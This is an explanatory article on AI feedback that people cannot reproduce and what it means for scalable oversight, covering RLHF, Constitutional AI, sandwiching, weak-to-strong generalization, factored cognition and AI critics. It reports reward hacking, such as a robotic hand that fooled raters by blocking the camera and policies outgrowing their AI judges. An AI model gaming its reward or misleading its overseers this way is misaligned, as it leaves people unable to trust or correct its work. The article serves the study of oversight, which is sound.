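# AI feedback that people cannot reproduce, and what it means for scalable oversight

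## How AI judgements came to be used as a training signal

AI feedback is a score, ranking or written critique that one AI system produces about another system's output. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, use this feedback to train new models, either alongside human feedback or in place of it. Early AI feedback mostly replaced judgements that people could have made themselves at greater expense. People cannot reproduce some AI feedback, because it covers more material than any realistic group could get through, requires expertise they lack, or depends on things they cannot see. Researchers in scalable oversight study how far to trust such feedback, as part of the wider problem of supervising AI systems on work that overseers cannot reliably evaluate unaided.

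### One round of training

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. This gives it a good deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to use it to answer questions well. Developers then refine it, in part through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by making attempts and receiving scores for them. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*.

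In each round, the training program picks a prompt, such as a request to explain why a bridge collapsed. The policy writes an answer, or often several, which can differ because it chooses words partly at random. A scorer assigns each answer a number, the reward. An update rule then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring answers less so. The program repeats this many times with new prompts.

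The score is the only information about the answer's quality that the update rule uses. If the scorer misses a false claim about the bridge's steel and rates the answer highly, the update makes that claim more likely, along with everything else in the answer.

In symbols, following *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,||\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

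Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is the policy's answer and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, so the first term is the average reward. The second term penalises the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include it because a reward tends to be reliable only for answers roughly similar to those it was built on. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, recalls an experiment on summarising Reddit posts in which optimising too hard for the reward produced repetitive and offensive summaries. The researchers used a penalty of this type to stop it.

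### Human feedback, by way of a model

A training run needs far more scores for a model's outputs than people can supply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore trains a second model to predict what people would prefer, and uses its predictions as the scores.

The first step is usually imitation: contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to produce similar ones. Next, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and workers choose the better. These choices become training data for a *reward model*, typically a language model that developers have altered to output a single number where it would otherwise output text. The usual way to connect numbers with choices is to assume that

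$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

where the left-hand side is the probability that a worker prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. Two answers with equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that workers really made come out as probable as possible. The reward model then takes the scorer's place in the loop, and reinforcement learning begins.

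Even in RLHF, no person scores the answers that the policy learns from during reinforcement learning. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) points out that the reward comes from an AI model and that human judgement enters earlier, typically through tens of thousands of comparisons. The reward is a prediction of what people would think of answers that nobody has read. At least in principle, someone could check that prediction by asking a worker to compare any pair of answers and seeing whether the reward model predicted the worker's choice.

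### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels about harm. They started with a model that human feedback had already made helpful, so it would help with almost any request.

In the first stage, they gave this model prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, 42,496 written by people and 140,335 by a model. After each answer, they instructed the model to criticise the answer in light of a written principle, and then to revise it. They repeated the criticism and revision four times per prompt. They then trained a fresh model to imitate the revisions.

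The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate *feedback model*, which people would now call an AI judge, received the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one of 16 principles chosen at random. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers based the label on the probabilities the judge gave to writing "A" or "B" next, so 80% for A and 20% for B produced a label of 0.8. This worked much better than rounding the label to 0 or 1. When they let the judge reason in writing before it chose, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and they got better results by limiting every label to between 0.4 and 0.6, which kept the judge's preference but removed most of its confidence.

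Bai and colleagues trained a reward model, which they call a preference model, on the 182,831 resulting comparisons and on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF. People still wrote the principles and worked examples in the judge's prompt and supplied every helpfulness label.

Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found the ones trained with AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than the ones trained with human feedback. Part of this difference may come from a change in what the developers asked for, rather than from AI labels being better than human ones. The test instructions told crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with a sensitive question over answers that dodged it. The human labels on harm were collected earlier, under instructions that asked only for the less harmful answer, and Bai and colleagues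 think those labels probably taught the older models to be evasive.

People could also do the task themselves. Any of those AI comparisons could have gone to a crowdworker, as such comparisons had in Anthropic's previous work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, accordingly treats RLAIF as a substitution. In the formula above, it replaces the probability that a human prefers $y_1$ with the probability that an AI judge does. The test is then how closely the AI probability tracks the human one, which is sensible as long as the human probability is worth tracking.

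RLAIF has since spread well beyond harmlessness training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues, who found RLAIF competitive with RLHF in some settings. Newer versions often drop the separate reward model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes a system in which a language model reasons in writing about an answer and issues the reward directly, with or without a correct answer to compare against. Reinforcement learning in this system improves both the judge and the policy.

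### Rewards that a program can check, and rewards that go wrong

For some tasks, developers can train a model without anyone judging its outputs by using a *verifiable reward*, which comes from a fixed check such as an answer key for a mathematics problem, a test suite for code, or a program that validates formal proofs. Cotra gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which probably makes moves that the best human players could not recognise as good. Nobody had to judge those moves during training, because the rules of Go determine who won. Cotra contrasts this with "fuzzy" tasks such as giving health advice, where no one can write down an adequate check. For fuzzy tasks, developers use reward models and AI judges.

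Any of these signals can fail through *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in the signal while the quality the developer wanted stops improving or gets worse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can shut its eyes, and if it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more mess. Reward hacking requires only a gap between the measure and the goal, and a process that searches hard for high values of the measure. It can happen without malice or much intelligence.

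Even a small gap between the reward and the true values can make hacking possible. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) considers a robot that cleans some or all of three rooms, where a clean attic has a true value of 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3. Suppose the reward counts rooms. The robot then prefers the attic and bedroom (2 points) to the kitchen alone (1 point), though their true values are 2.5 and 3. Raising the bedroom's true value to 2 removes the problem, since no single room is then worth more than any two. In this setting, hacking is possible exactly when one set of rooms has a higher reward but a lower true value than another. The reward's designer would have to know the true values rather well to be sure that no such pair exists.

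Constitutional AI reported that too much training made the policy overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or led it to attach stock reassurances to its replies, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". These effects were mild, and later experiments have measured much larger effects of training against an AI judge.

### Supervising work that the supervisor cannot assess

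The term *scalable oversight* also goes back to Amodei and colleagues, who used it for a narrower problem than it now covers. In their example, a cleaning robot should ideally maximise how happy its user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The user can evaluate the robot's work well, but not often enough to train it that way alone.

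By 2022 the concern had shifted from the cost of human supervision to whether people were capable of it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Spending more hours on supervision would not necessarily help. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI, explains in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that AI progress lets models do harder tasks without making people able to reliably evaluate harder tasks.

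This makes methods hard to test, because overseers who cannot tell good work from bad have no obvious way to tell whether a method has helped them. Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, which means trying methods out on tasks that someone else can judge. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, and the experts grade the result. People who cannot program might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could, or people who know only English might try to supervise translation into French. Bowman and colleagues spell out an essential rule, which is that the non-experts get no help from the experts until the grading, not even through existing written materials.

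They also ran a simplified version. Participants used an unreliable chatbot to help them answer 100 multiple-choice questions, either specialised exam questions or questions about a 5,000-word story with a five-minute limit. People with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These figures come from four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who did so well unaided (84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the others) that the model could not improve their score. They used answer keys in place of experts and did not retrain the model. The result is best taken as a sign that such experiments are feasible.

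Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to users who want software built but lack the expertise to specify it fully or check it. Leike (2024) notes in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the design is limited because at some point there will be no better-qualified people left to hire.

A related experiment does without the people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model stand in for the human supervisor, and trained a much larger model on the small one's fallible labels. To score the outcome they defined the *performance gap recovered*:

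$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

The strong ceiling is the large model's score when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. If the large model reaches 72% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered 12 of the 20 points between them, a PGR of 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the large model does no better than the small one, and negative if it does worse.

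When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. They recovered nearly 80% with an adjustment that encouraged the student to trust its own confident answers. Results were much worse for predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is the job of a reward model. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a ratio, so recovering 1.2 points out of 2 gives the same 0.6 as recovering 12 out of 20. Computing it also requires correct labels, so it can only be used on tasks where someone already knows the answers.

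### Two conditions for AI supervision

Bai and colleagues wrote that an AI supervisor might provide oversight for very capable systems if its capabilities can grow in proportion to theirs and if it remains aligned with the goals and constraints that its developers intend.

A judge needs both ability and the right goals, and it can have one without the other. If it has the right goals but too little ability, it will reward mistakes it cannot detect, and the policy will learn to make them. A capable judge with the wrong goals is arguably worse, because training passes its preferences on to the policy and its verdicts may look competent to anyone who samples them. The 2022 experiment barely tested the judge's ability, because both the judge and a crowdworker could tell which of two chat replies was less harmful.

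It is no longer safe to assume that an AI judge is better at a task than the policy it trains. In the experiments of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the policy began slightly worse at the task than its AI judge and overtook it after a small amount of training. A judge can thus fall behind within a single training run. This matters more now because frontier models contribute to the development of their own successors, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026).

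## What it means that people cannot reproduce a piece of feedback

A chess engine is a program that scores any position by how much better one side stands, usually in units of a pawn. Suppose it scores a position +0.6, a small advantage for White. A beginner could not have come up with that number. A grandmaster with half an hour might conclude that White is slightly better, and anyone could get close to +0.6 in seconds by running another engine. So whether people can reproduce the engine's feedback depends on who they are, how long they have, what tools they may use and how closely they have to match it.

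### A definition

*Reproducible feedback* is feedback that a stated group of people, with stated time, tools and information, could produce themselves to a stated accuracy. Accuracy here means closeness to the AI's feedback. Write $f(x)$ for the score an AI judge gives to item $x$, and $h(x)$ for the score the people arrive at within their limits and without seeing $f(x)$. The judge's feedback is reproducible for that group if

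$$P_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left(|h(x) - f(x)| \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of items that need scores, $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference that still counts as a match, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable share of mismatches. With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, the people have to match the judge on at least 90% of items. If the judge only picks the better of two answers, a match means picking the same one.

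The time limit is needed because people with unlimited time could reproduce almost any feedback. A language model computes its output by multiplying and adding numbers, which people could in principle do with pencil and paper. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations for each word or part of a word it writes. At ten seconds per operation, one person would need more than 60,000 years for each. Similarly, without a limit on tools, people could run the AI judge and copy its verdicts, which would not help anyone decide whether to trust it.

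Feedback can meet the definition without being good. If a judge assigned scores at random, no group could match them, so a failure to reproduce feedback is no evidence that the feedback is better than what people would have given. People who do match the judge may be making the same mistakes.

### Five reasons people fall short

Sometimes people cannot reproduce feedback because there is too much of it. If a developer wants expert grades for 100,000 answers and each takes 15 minutes, the grading takes 25,000 hours, or about 12.5 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Fifty experts could finish in about three months, so money helps. But in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) count the tradeoff between cost and quality among the problems that no version of RLHF can fully escape, because every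 budget is finite. Long conversations take longer to rate, so including them means collecting fewer ratings or worse ones. No such budget would cover reproducing a chess engine's evaluations by hand. An engine can evaluate millions of positions while choosing one move, although a club player could assess many of them at a glance.

When volume is the only obstacle, people can reproduce any single grade, so they can check a random sample. Grading 400 of the 100,000 answers would take 100 hours and would show how often the experts agree with the AI judge, to within about five percentage points. A sample is much worse at finding rare errors. If the judge makes a particular mistake on one answer in 1,000, the full set will contain about 100 cases, but a sample of 400 will contain none of them about two thirds of the time. This is a serious weakness if the judge's scores will be used as a reward,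 because training can make a rare but well-rewarded mistake common.

Expertise can also be so scarce that a bigger budget adds little feedback. If only 20 mathematicians can assess proofs in some narrow area, and each can spare 50 hours a year, they would need 25 years to give 100,000 grades at 15 minutes each. Training more mathematicians also takes years. A developer might train a judge on the few grades these experts provide, but would then depend on how well the judge generalizes to new proofs. Chess has a mild version of this problem. Most players can see that a side that has lost its queen for nothing is in trouble, but judging a quiet position with equal material may take a grandmaster.

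Inconsistency between raters is another obstacle. Two grandmasters might agree on the best move but rate the position differently, one at +0.3 and the other at +1, which leaves no single human score to compare with the engine's. Averaging many ratings removes the random part of such differences, and asking for comparisons instead of scores may remove some of the rest, but neither helps much if the raters want different things.

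People may also lack information that the judge has, or that the task requires. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment by Krakovna and others, who used human feedback to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The raters saw flat images of a three-dimensional scene, and the policy learned to move the hand between the camera and the object, because in the images this looked the same as reaching it. A second camera might have helped the raters, whereas more skill would not have helped much. Chess hardly has this problem because both players see the whole board, though a photograph of the board leaves out whose turn it is and whether the king has already moved, which affects whether it may castle. Casper and colleagues add that a rater with too little time or attention is effectively in the same position as one who cannot see everything.

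Finally, the feedback may need *discernment* that no feasible group has. The best chess engines beat every human player, and an engine may rank one quiet move above another because of consequences twenty moves later. A panel of the world's best grandmasters, given a week for each position and no engine, would probably agree with the engine about most positions and go wrong mainly on those where its evaluation is better than theirs. Leike warned of this situation, in which nobody better qualified is left to hire.

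It is hard to show that people lack discernment, because where one group fails, another group or better tools might have succeeded. Casper and colleagues cite work by Saunders and others in which people evaluating a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. This is good evidence that time alone is not enough, but it cannot show that no person could detect the errors, since somebody had to know about them to count how many the evaluators missed.

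### Producing, checking and endorsing

People can sometimes test feedback that they could not have produced. Suppose an AI critic reviews a piece of mathematics and objects that 8,051 is not a prime number, because it equals 83 × 97. A person would need some work to find those factors but only one multiplication to check them. If the number is hundreds of digits long, people may be unable to find its factors with any computer they have, but a laptop can still multiply the factors almost instantly. Such feedback is irreproducible but *checkable*, meaning that people can test whether it is correct, regardless of whether they could have produced it.

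A chess engine gives some feedback that people can check and some that they cannot. If it reports a forced checkmate in three moves, a player who would never have found it can go through the opponent's possible replies and confirm that each leads to mate. The player cannot check a score of +0.6 this way. The engine can display the line of play it expects, but the score also depends on a vast number of alternatives that it examined and rejected. A critic's objection to a long argument can be equally hard to check if the critic cannot locate the flaw.

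The robotic hand is an example of the opposite, feedback that is reproducible but wrong. Anyone who saw the same images would probably have approved of the same movements, and so would an AI judge trained on the raters' choices. A developer could have measured nearly perfect agreement between the raters and such a judge even though the hand was touching nothing. Reproducing a piece of feedback only confirms that people would give it again in the same circumstances.

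*Endorsing* feedback means deciding that it is the right thing to train on, which involves a judgement about goals as well as correctness. Someone building a chess program for beginners to practise against might accept that an engine has found the strongest move and still not want to reward the program for playing it, because a beginner would learn nothing from losing to it. People also endorse feedback that they can neither produce nor check. Grandmasters prepare for tournaments with engines whose evaluations they often could not justify, because the engines have a record of winning games. AI judges have no such clear record on health advice or research plans.

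### Whether enough people can replace one better judge

If one person cannot match an AI judge, perhaps a large enough group can. The best-known argument for this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who proved a theorem about juries in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. An odd number $n$ of voters each have the same probability $p$ of being right, and their votes are independent, so that learning whether one voter is right gives no information about the others. The probability that the majority is right is

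$$P(\text{majority correct}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half the voters are right. If $p$ is above one half, this increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time give a correct majority about 65% of the time, and 101 such voters give one about 98% of the time.

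The effect reverses when $p$ is below one half. If 101 voters are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further. So a large panel can make up for weak judgement, provided each member is right more than half the time on the question at hand.

Independence is the more demanding condition. Raters who never discuss their answers can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes this to common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods, or conditions that affect everyone's judgement at once. For example, if one juror believes a lying witness, the others are more likely to have believed that witness too.

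A simple calculation shows how much this matters. In each row below, a voter is right 60% of the time on average. Votes are independent within each type of question, but in the second and third rows some types are harder for everybody.

| How often each voter is right | Average voter | Majority of 101 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 98% |
| 70% on four fifths of questions, 20% on the rest | 60% | 80% |
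| 90% on two fifths of questions, 40% on the rest | 60% | 41% |

In the second row, a fifth of the questions mislead most people, and the majority gets almost all of those questions wrong. Adding more voters would not raise its accuracy above 80%. In the third row, the majority does worse than a single voter chosen at random, because most of the questions are slightly misleading and voting turns a slight tendency to be wrong into a near certainty.

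Applying the theorem to each type of question separately makes the votes closer to independent. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it also makes the other condition, that people are right more often than not, harder to satisfy. People may meet that condition across all questions, but they are unlikely to meet it for every specific type, such as cases where an honest-looking witness is lying.

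AI outputs can present raters with many misleading questions. Casper and colleagues note that models trained with human feedback can sound confident when they are wrong, which can lead people to rate them more highly. A persuasive error biases all the raters in the same direction. Shared instructions can have the same effect, and probably did in the human labels used to train Anthropic's older, evasive models. Panels of AI judges have a similar weakness if their errors overlap. Voting still helps where people's errors are mostly random, but it helps least on the items where a better judge would be useful.

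### Splitting a question among many people

Every voter in Condorcet's theorem has to answer the whole question. A group can instead break the question into parts for different people to answer, so that together they can do something no member could do alone. Researchers call this *factored cognition*. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes its central idea as splitting a complex task, repeatedly if necessary, into self-contained sub-tasks that are easier than the original. A sub-task is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing what it is for. For example, someone working on one part of a hard physics problem need not know that it has anything to do with physics.

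Breaking a question into parts is a more promising answer to a lack of discernment than voting, because each part could be easy even if the whole is beyond everyone. There is no obstacle in principle. Ought (2018), a non-profit that studied factored cognition, built a system that breaks questions down and records how people answered the parts. One of its engineers used the system to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal language that can express any computation. After people had worked through two small examples, the system could evaluate every other expression by itself. But these questions break down according to fixed rules, and nobody knows such rules for judging a research plan.

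Ought tried a loose version of the idea with people in late 2018. Programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of problems that require both some mathematics and a working program. Each programmer had ten minutes, then left the code and notes for another who had not seen the problem. Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them, and solved four.

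The longest relay involved 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work. They made considerable progress, but one line of the code still contained a mistake when the last player finished. None of them could both understand the program and find the mistake in ten minutes. One participant later recalled ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. This participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that required no understanding of the larger problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

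The four solutions out of 40 are weak evidence against factored cognition. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and 48 hours spread over 40 problems is only 72 minutes each. Many relays therefore stopped when even a lone player might still have needed more time. Ought also acknowledged that some participants could not have solved the problems under any arrangement. Players also did not have to divide the problem into self-contained parts, because everyone could see the whole problem and all the notes.

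In a stricter set of experiments, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Each person saw one sub-question at a time, usually for 90 seconds. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. The groups solved only a few questions in their one-hour sessions, though Ought was confident that with practice and more time they could learn to solve them reliably. If this overhead is typical, it makes the problem of volume much worse, since the 100,000 expert grades would take 250,000 hours if each took ten times as long.

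Ought (2020) then studied a task closer to feedback, splitting the evaluation of an argument among judges. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert built a case for the claim from smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations to undermine that case. The judges never saw the review. Each judged a single step, such as whether some quotations supported one of the smaller claims, and the original claim passed only if every step passed.

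Judges who saw the claim alone did no better than chance. With the argument split into an average of about four steps, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly, or 69%. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The gain is modest, since rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. It also may not hold up on new claims, because Ought chose afterwards how to combine the judges' ratings and how high a rating a step needed to pass, and these are the best results it could get. Another reasonable choice gave 59%. Part of the problem was that judges disagreed widely about the same step.

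Some of the errors came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which could suggest teenagers. Readers of the full review could tell that they were young adults, since one had graduated from college. But the evidence was scattered through the text and would not fit into a short quotation, so the judges lacked information that each of them could easily have used. Splitting a task makes each part easier but removes context, and it is unclear how often people can still make a hard judgement correctly without that context.

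### Experts without a shared standard

Both voting and splitting up the work assume there is a correct answer to find. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied a field where experts may disagree about what counts as correct. They had four language models respond to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other problems. Three certified psychiatrists rated the 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. The psychiatrists had detailed descriptions of every score and began with a 90-minute session to practise and discuss their differences.

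The main measure of agreement was the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. The rest comes from differences between raters and from noise. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly regard anything below 0.4 as poor. For single ratings, the psychiatrists' ICC ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries, which covers how clearly a response acknowledges the limits of an AI system.

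The disagreement was smaller in everyday terms than these figures suggest. If most responses are of similar quality, the ICC will be low even when raters' scores are fairly close, because the responses themselves vary so little. The psychiatrists' scores typically deviated by about half a point on the five-point scale. The deviation was largest for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602) or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), and smallest for those about ADHD (0.461).

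On boundaries, however, the disagreement was large and systematic. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Of the 170 responses that Expert A gave a 4, Expert C gave 163 a 2. In interviews afterwards, Expert C said that to score high, a response had to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough for the response to recommend professional help and not pretend to be therapy. Expert A's scores averaged 3.8 and Expert C's averaged 2.1, so a reward model trained on the average of the two would learn to give scores of about 3, which reflects neither expert's standard.

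A program that gave every response a 2 without reading it would agree with Expert C 92% of the time, so matching that one expert would be easy and almost worthless. Any accuracy requirement in the definition of reproducible feedback therefore has to be well above what someone could achieve without reading the responses.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they hold coherent but incompatible views of good care, and that more discussion would not fix this. The boundaries scores support this conclusion well. The evidence is weaker for the other factors, because there were only three psychiatrists and each rated every response once, so nobody can tell how often they would have scored the same response differently a second time.

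More raters could make the average stable. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings is

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1) \cdot \text{ICC}_1}$$

Single ratings have an ICC of 0.087, so it takes the average of about 32 psychiatrists' ratings to reach 0.75, which researchers usually call excellent. A second panel of 32 would then produce similar averages, assuming that these three psychiatrists are typical of the profession. But the averages would reflect the psychiatrists' mix of standards, and no one would have decided that the AI system should learn that mix.

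For boundaries, a developer could choose one of the two standards. If the rule were that a response must state that it comes from an AI, almost anyone could apply it in seconds, and the experts would disagree about whether to endorse it. The severity of potential harm, where the ICC was 0.186, is harder to settle with a rule. One of the psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response." A reassuring reply could comfort someone or delay their treatment for years, depending on who they are and what they do next, and the raters had only the text.

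## When AI feedback is more accurate than human feedback

Nobody could say whether an AI judge was more accurate than the psychiatrists about boundaries, because the psychiatrists had no common standard to judge it by. Other questions have a right answer, even if it is hard to find, such as whether a program contains a bug or a proof has a gap. An AI judge may answer these correctly more often than people do, but the most common way of testing AI judges cannot show this.

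### Why agreement is the wrong test

Developers usually test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones. Suppose people answer some yes-or-no questions and are right 80% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of questions on which they agree is

$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.77$$

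If people are right 80% of the time, an AI judge that copied all their answers would agree with them 100% of the time but be right only 80% of the time. A developer who chose the judge that agreed with people most often would choose this one over a more accurate judge.

If people answer 80% of the questions correctly, a judge that is never wrong will agree with them on exactly 80%. Any judge that agrees with them more often must be repeating some of their mistakes. Lower agreement can correspond to very different levels of accuracy. A judge with 77% agreement could be right 97% of the time if it is correct wherever people are wrong, or only 57% of the time if it makes all of their mistakes and adds others.

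Researchers often report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same mix of answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the right answer is yes half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 in the example. The AI that is right 95% of the time then has a kappa of 0.54, and an infallible judge has a kappa of 0.60. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a benchmark that compares 54 AI judges with human annotators in a sort of Turing test, treats any kappa below 0.61 as a significant deviation from how people judge. An infallible judge would score below that threshold if the benchmark's annotators were right 80% of the time.

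An AI's agreement with people is more informative when compared with how often people agree with each other. Two people who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 68% of questions. An AI that agrees with each of them on 77% is probably more accurate than either. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) makes this comparison for an AI judge that labels how AI models respond when users disagree with them. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert, and 0.54 between two experts. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) accepts its AI judges because their agreement with five experts was within the range of the experts' agreement with one another. Both results suggest that the AI judges are about as good as one more expert. But an AI that had learned the mistakes experts tend to share could get the same figures.

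Relying on agreement can also lead developers to choose poor judges. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that, when items are ambiguous or raters have good reasons to differ, the usual methods can select judges that perform up to 34% worse than the judges other methods would select.

To show that an AI judge is more accurate than people, researchers need a source of truth other than those people's verdicts. They can plant errors in known places, use an answer key, or wait to see whether a program crashes or a prediction comes true. Planted errors may differ from natural ones, though, and answer keys exist only for questions someone has already settled.

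### Flaws that people miss and flaws that models invent

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether an AI critic helps people find flaws in summaries. They trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries that covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Some of the summaries contained a subtle flaw that the people who wrote them had planted and recorded. Workers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, with no time limit. Some worked alone, and others could use or edit up to eight critiques from the model.

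Workers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's help. The average number of critiques per summary that the summary's author accepted as valid rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The author accepted about the same share of critiques, 73% when workers had no help and 71% when they did, so the workers did not just approve whatever the model suggested. But because they made more critiques, they also made more invalid ones, roughly 0.4 per summary compared with 0.2. The model could not have replaced the workers, since people found its critiques helpful much less often than human ones.

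Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reported that an AI critic could find more planted bugs than people. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI instructed them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, with RLHF. The planted bugs made the rankings more reliable, because the contractors knew of at least one problem that a good critique should mention.

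For comparison, contractors also reviewed the code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself.

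Neither comparison was entirely fair. The planted bugs favored the model because they resembled the ones CriticGPT had trained on, while the natural bugs favored people because a person had already spotted all of them. The contractors were typical of those who produced ChatGPT's training data, and McAleese and colleagues are sure that some people could do better than the models. They think the contractors fell behind mainly because their reviews were shorter, and to a lesser extent because they did not know particular Python libraries or because the bugs were hard. If so, much of the model's advantage came from thoroughness.

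CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. People were worse than CriticGPT at finding real bugs, but contractors who edited its critiques invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, and their critiques were about as comprehensive.

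OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. These figures are hard to compare because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. About three quarters of the critic's warnings did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

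The critic did worse in an experiment that had an answer key. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem and had 20 minutes to decide which one passed the tests, without running the code. An early critic's comments did not significantly change their accuracy. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they sampled many solutions to find convincing ones, but only one critique of each. The result is a reason to be careful about the rest of the study, which mostly assumed that people who see more bugs will also give better training labels.

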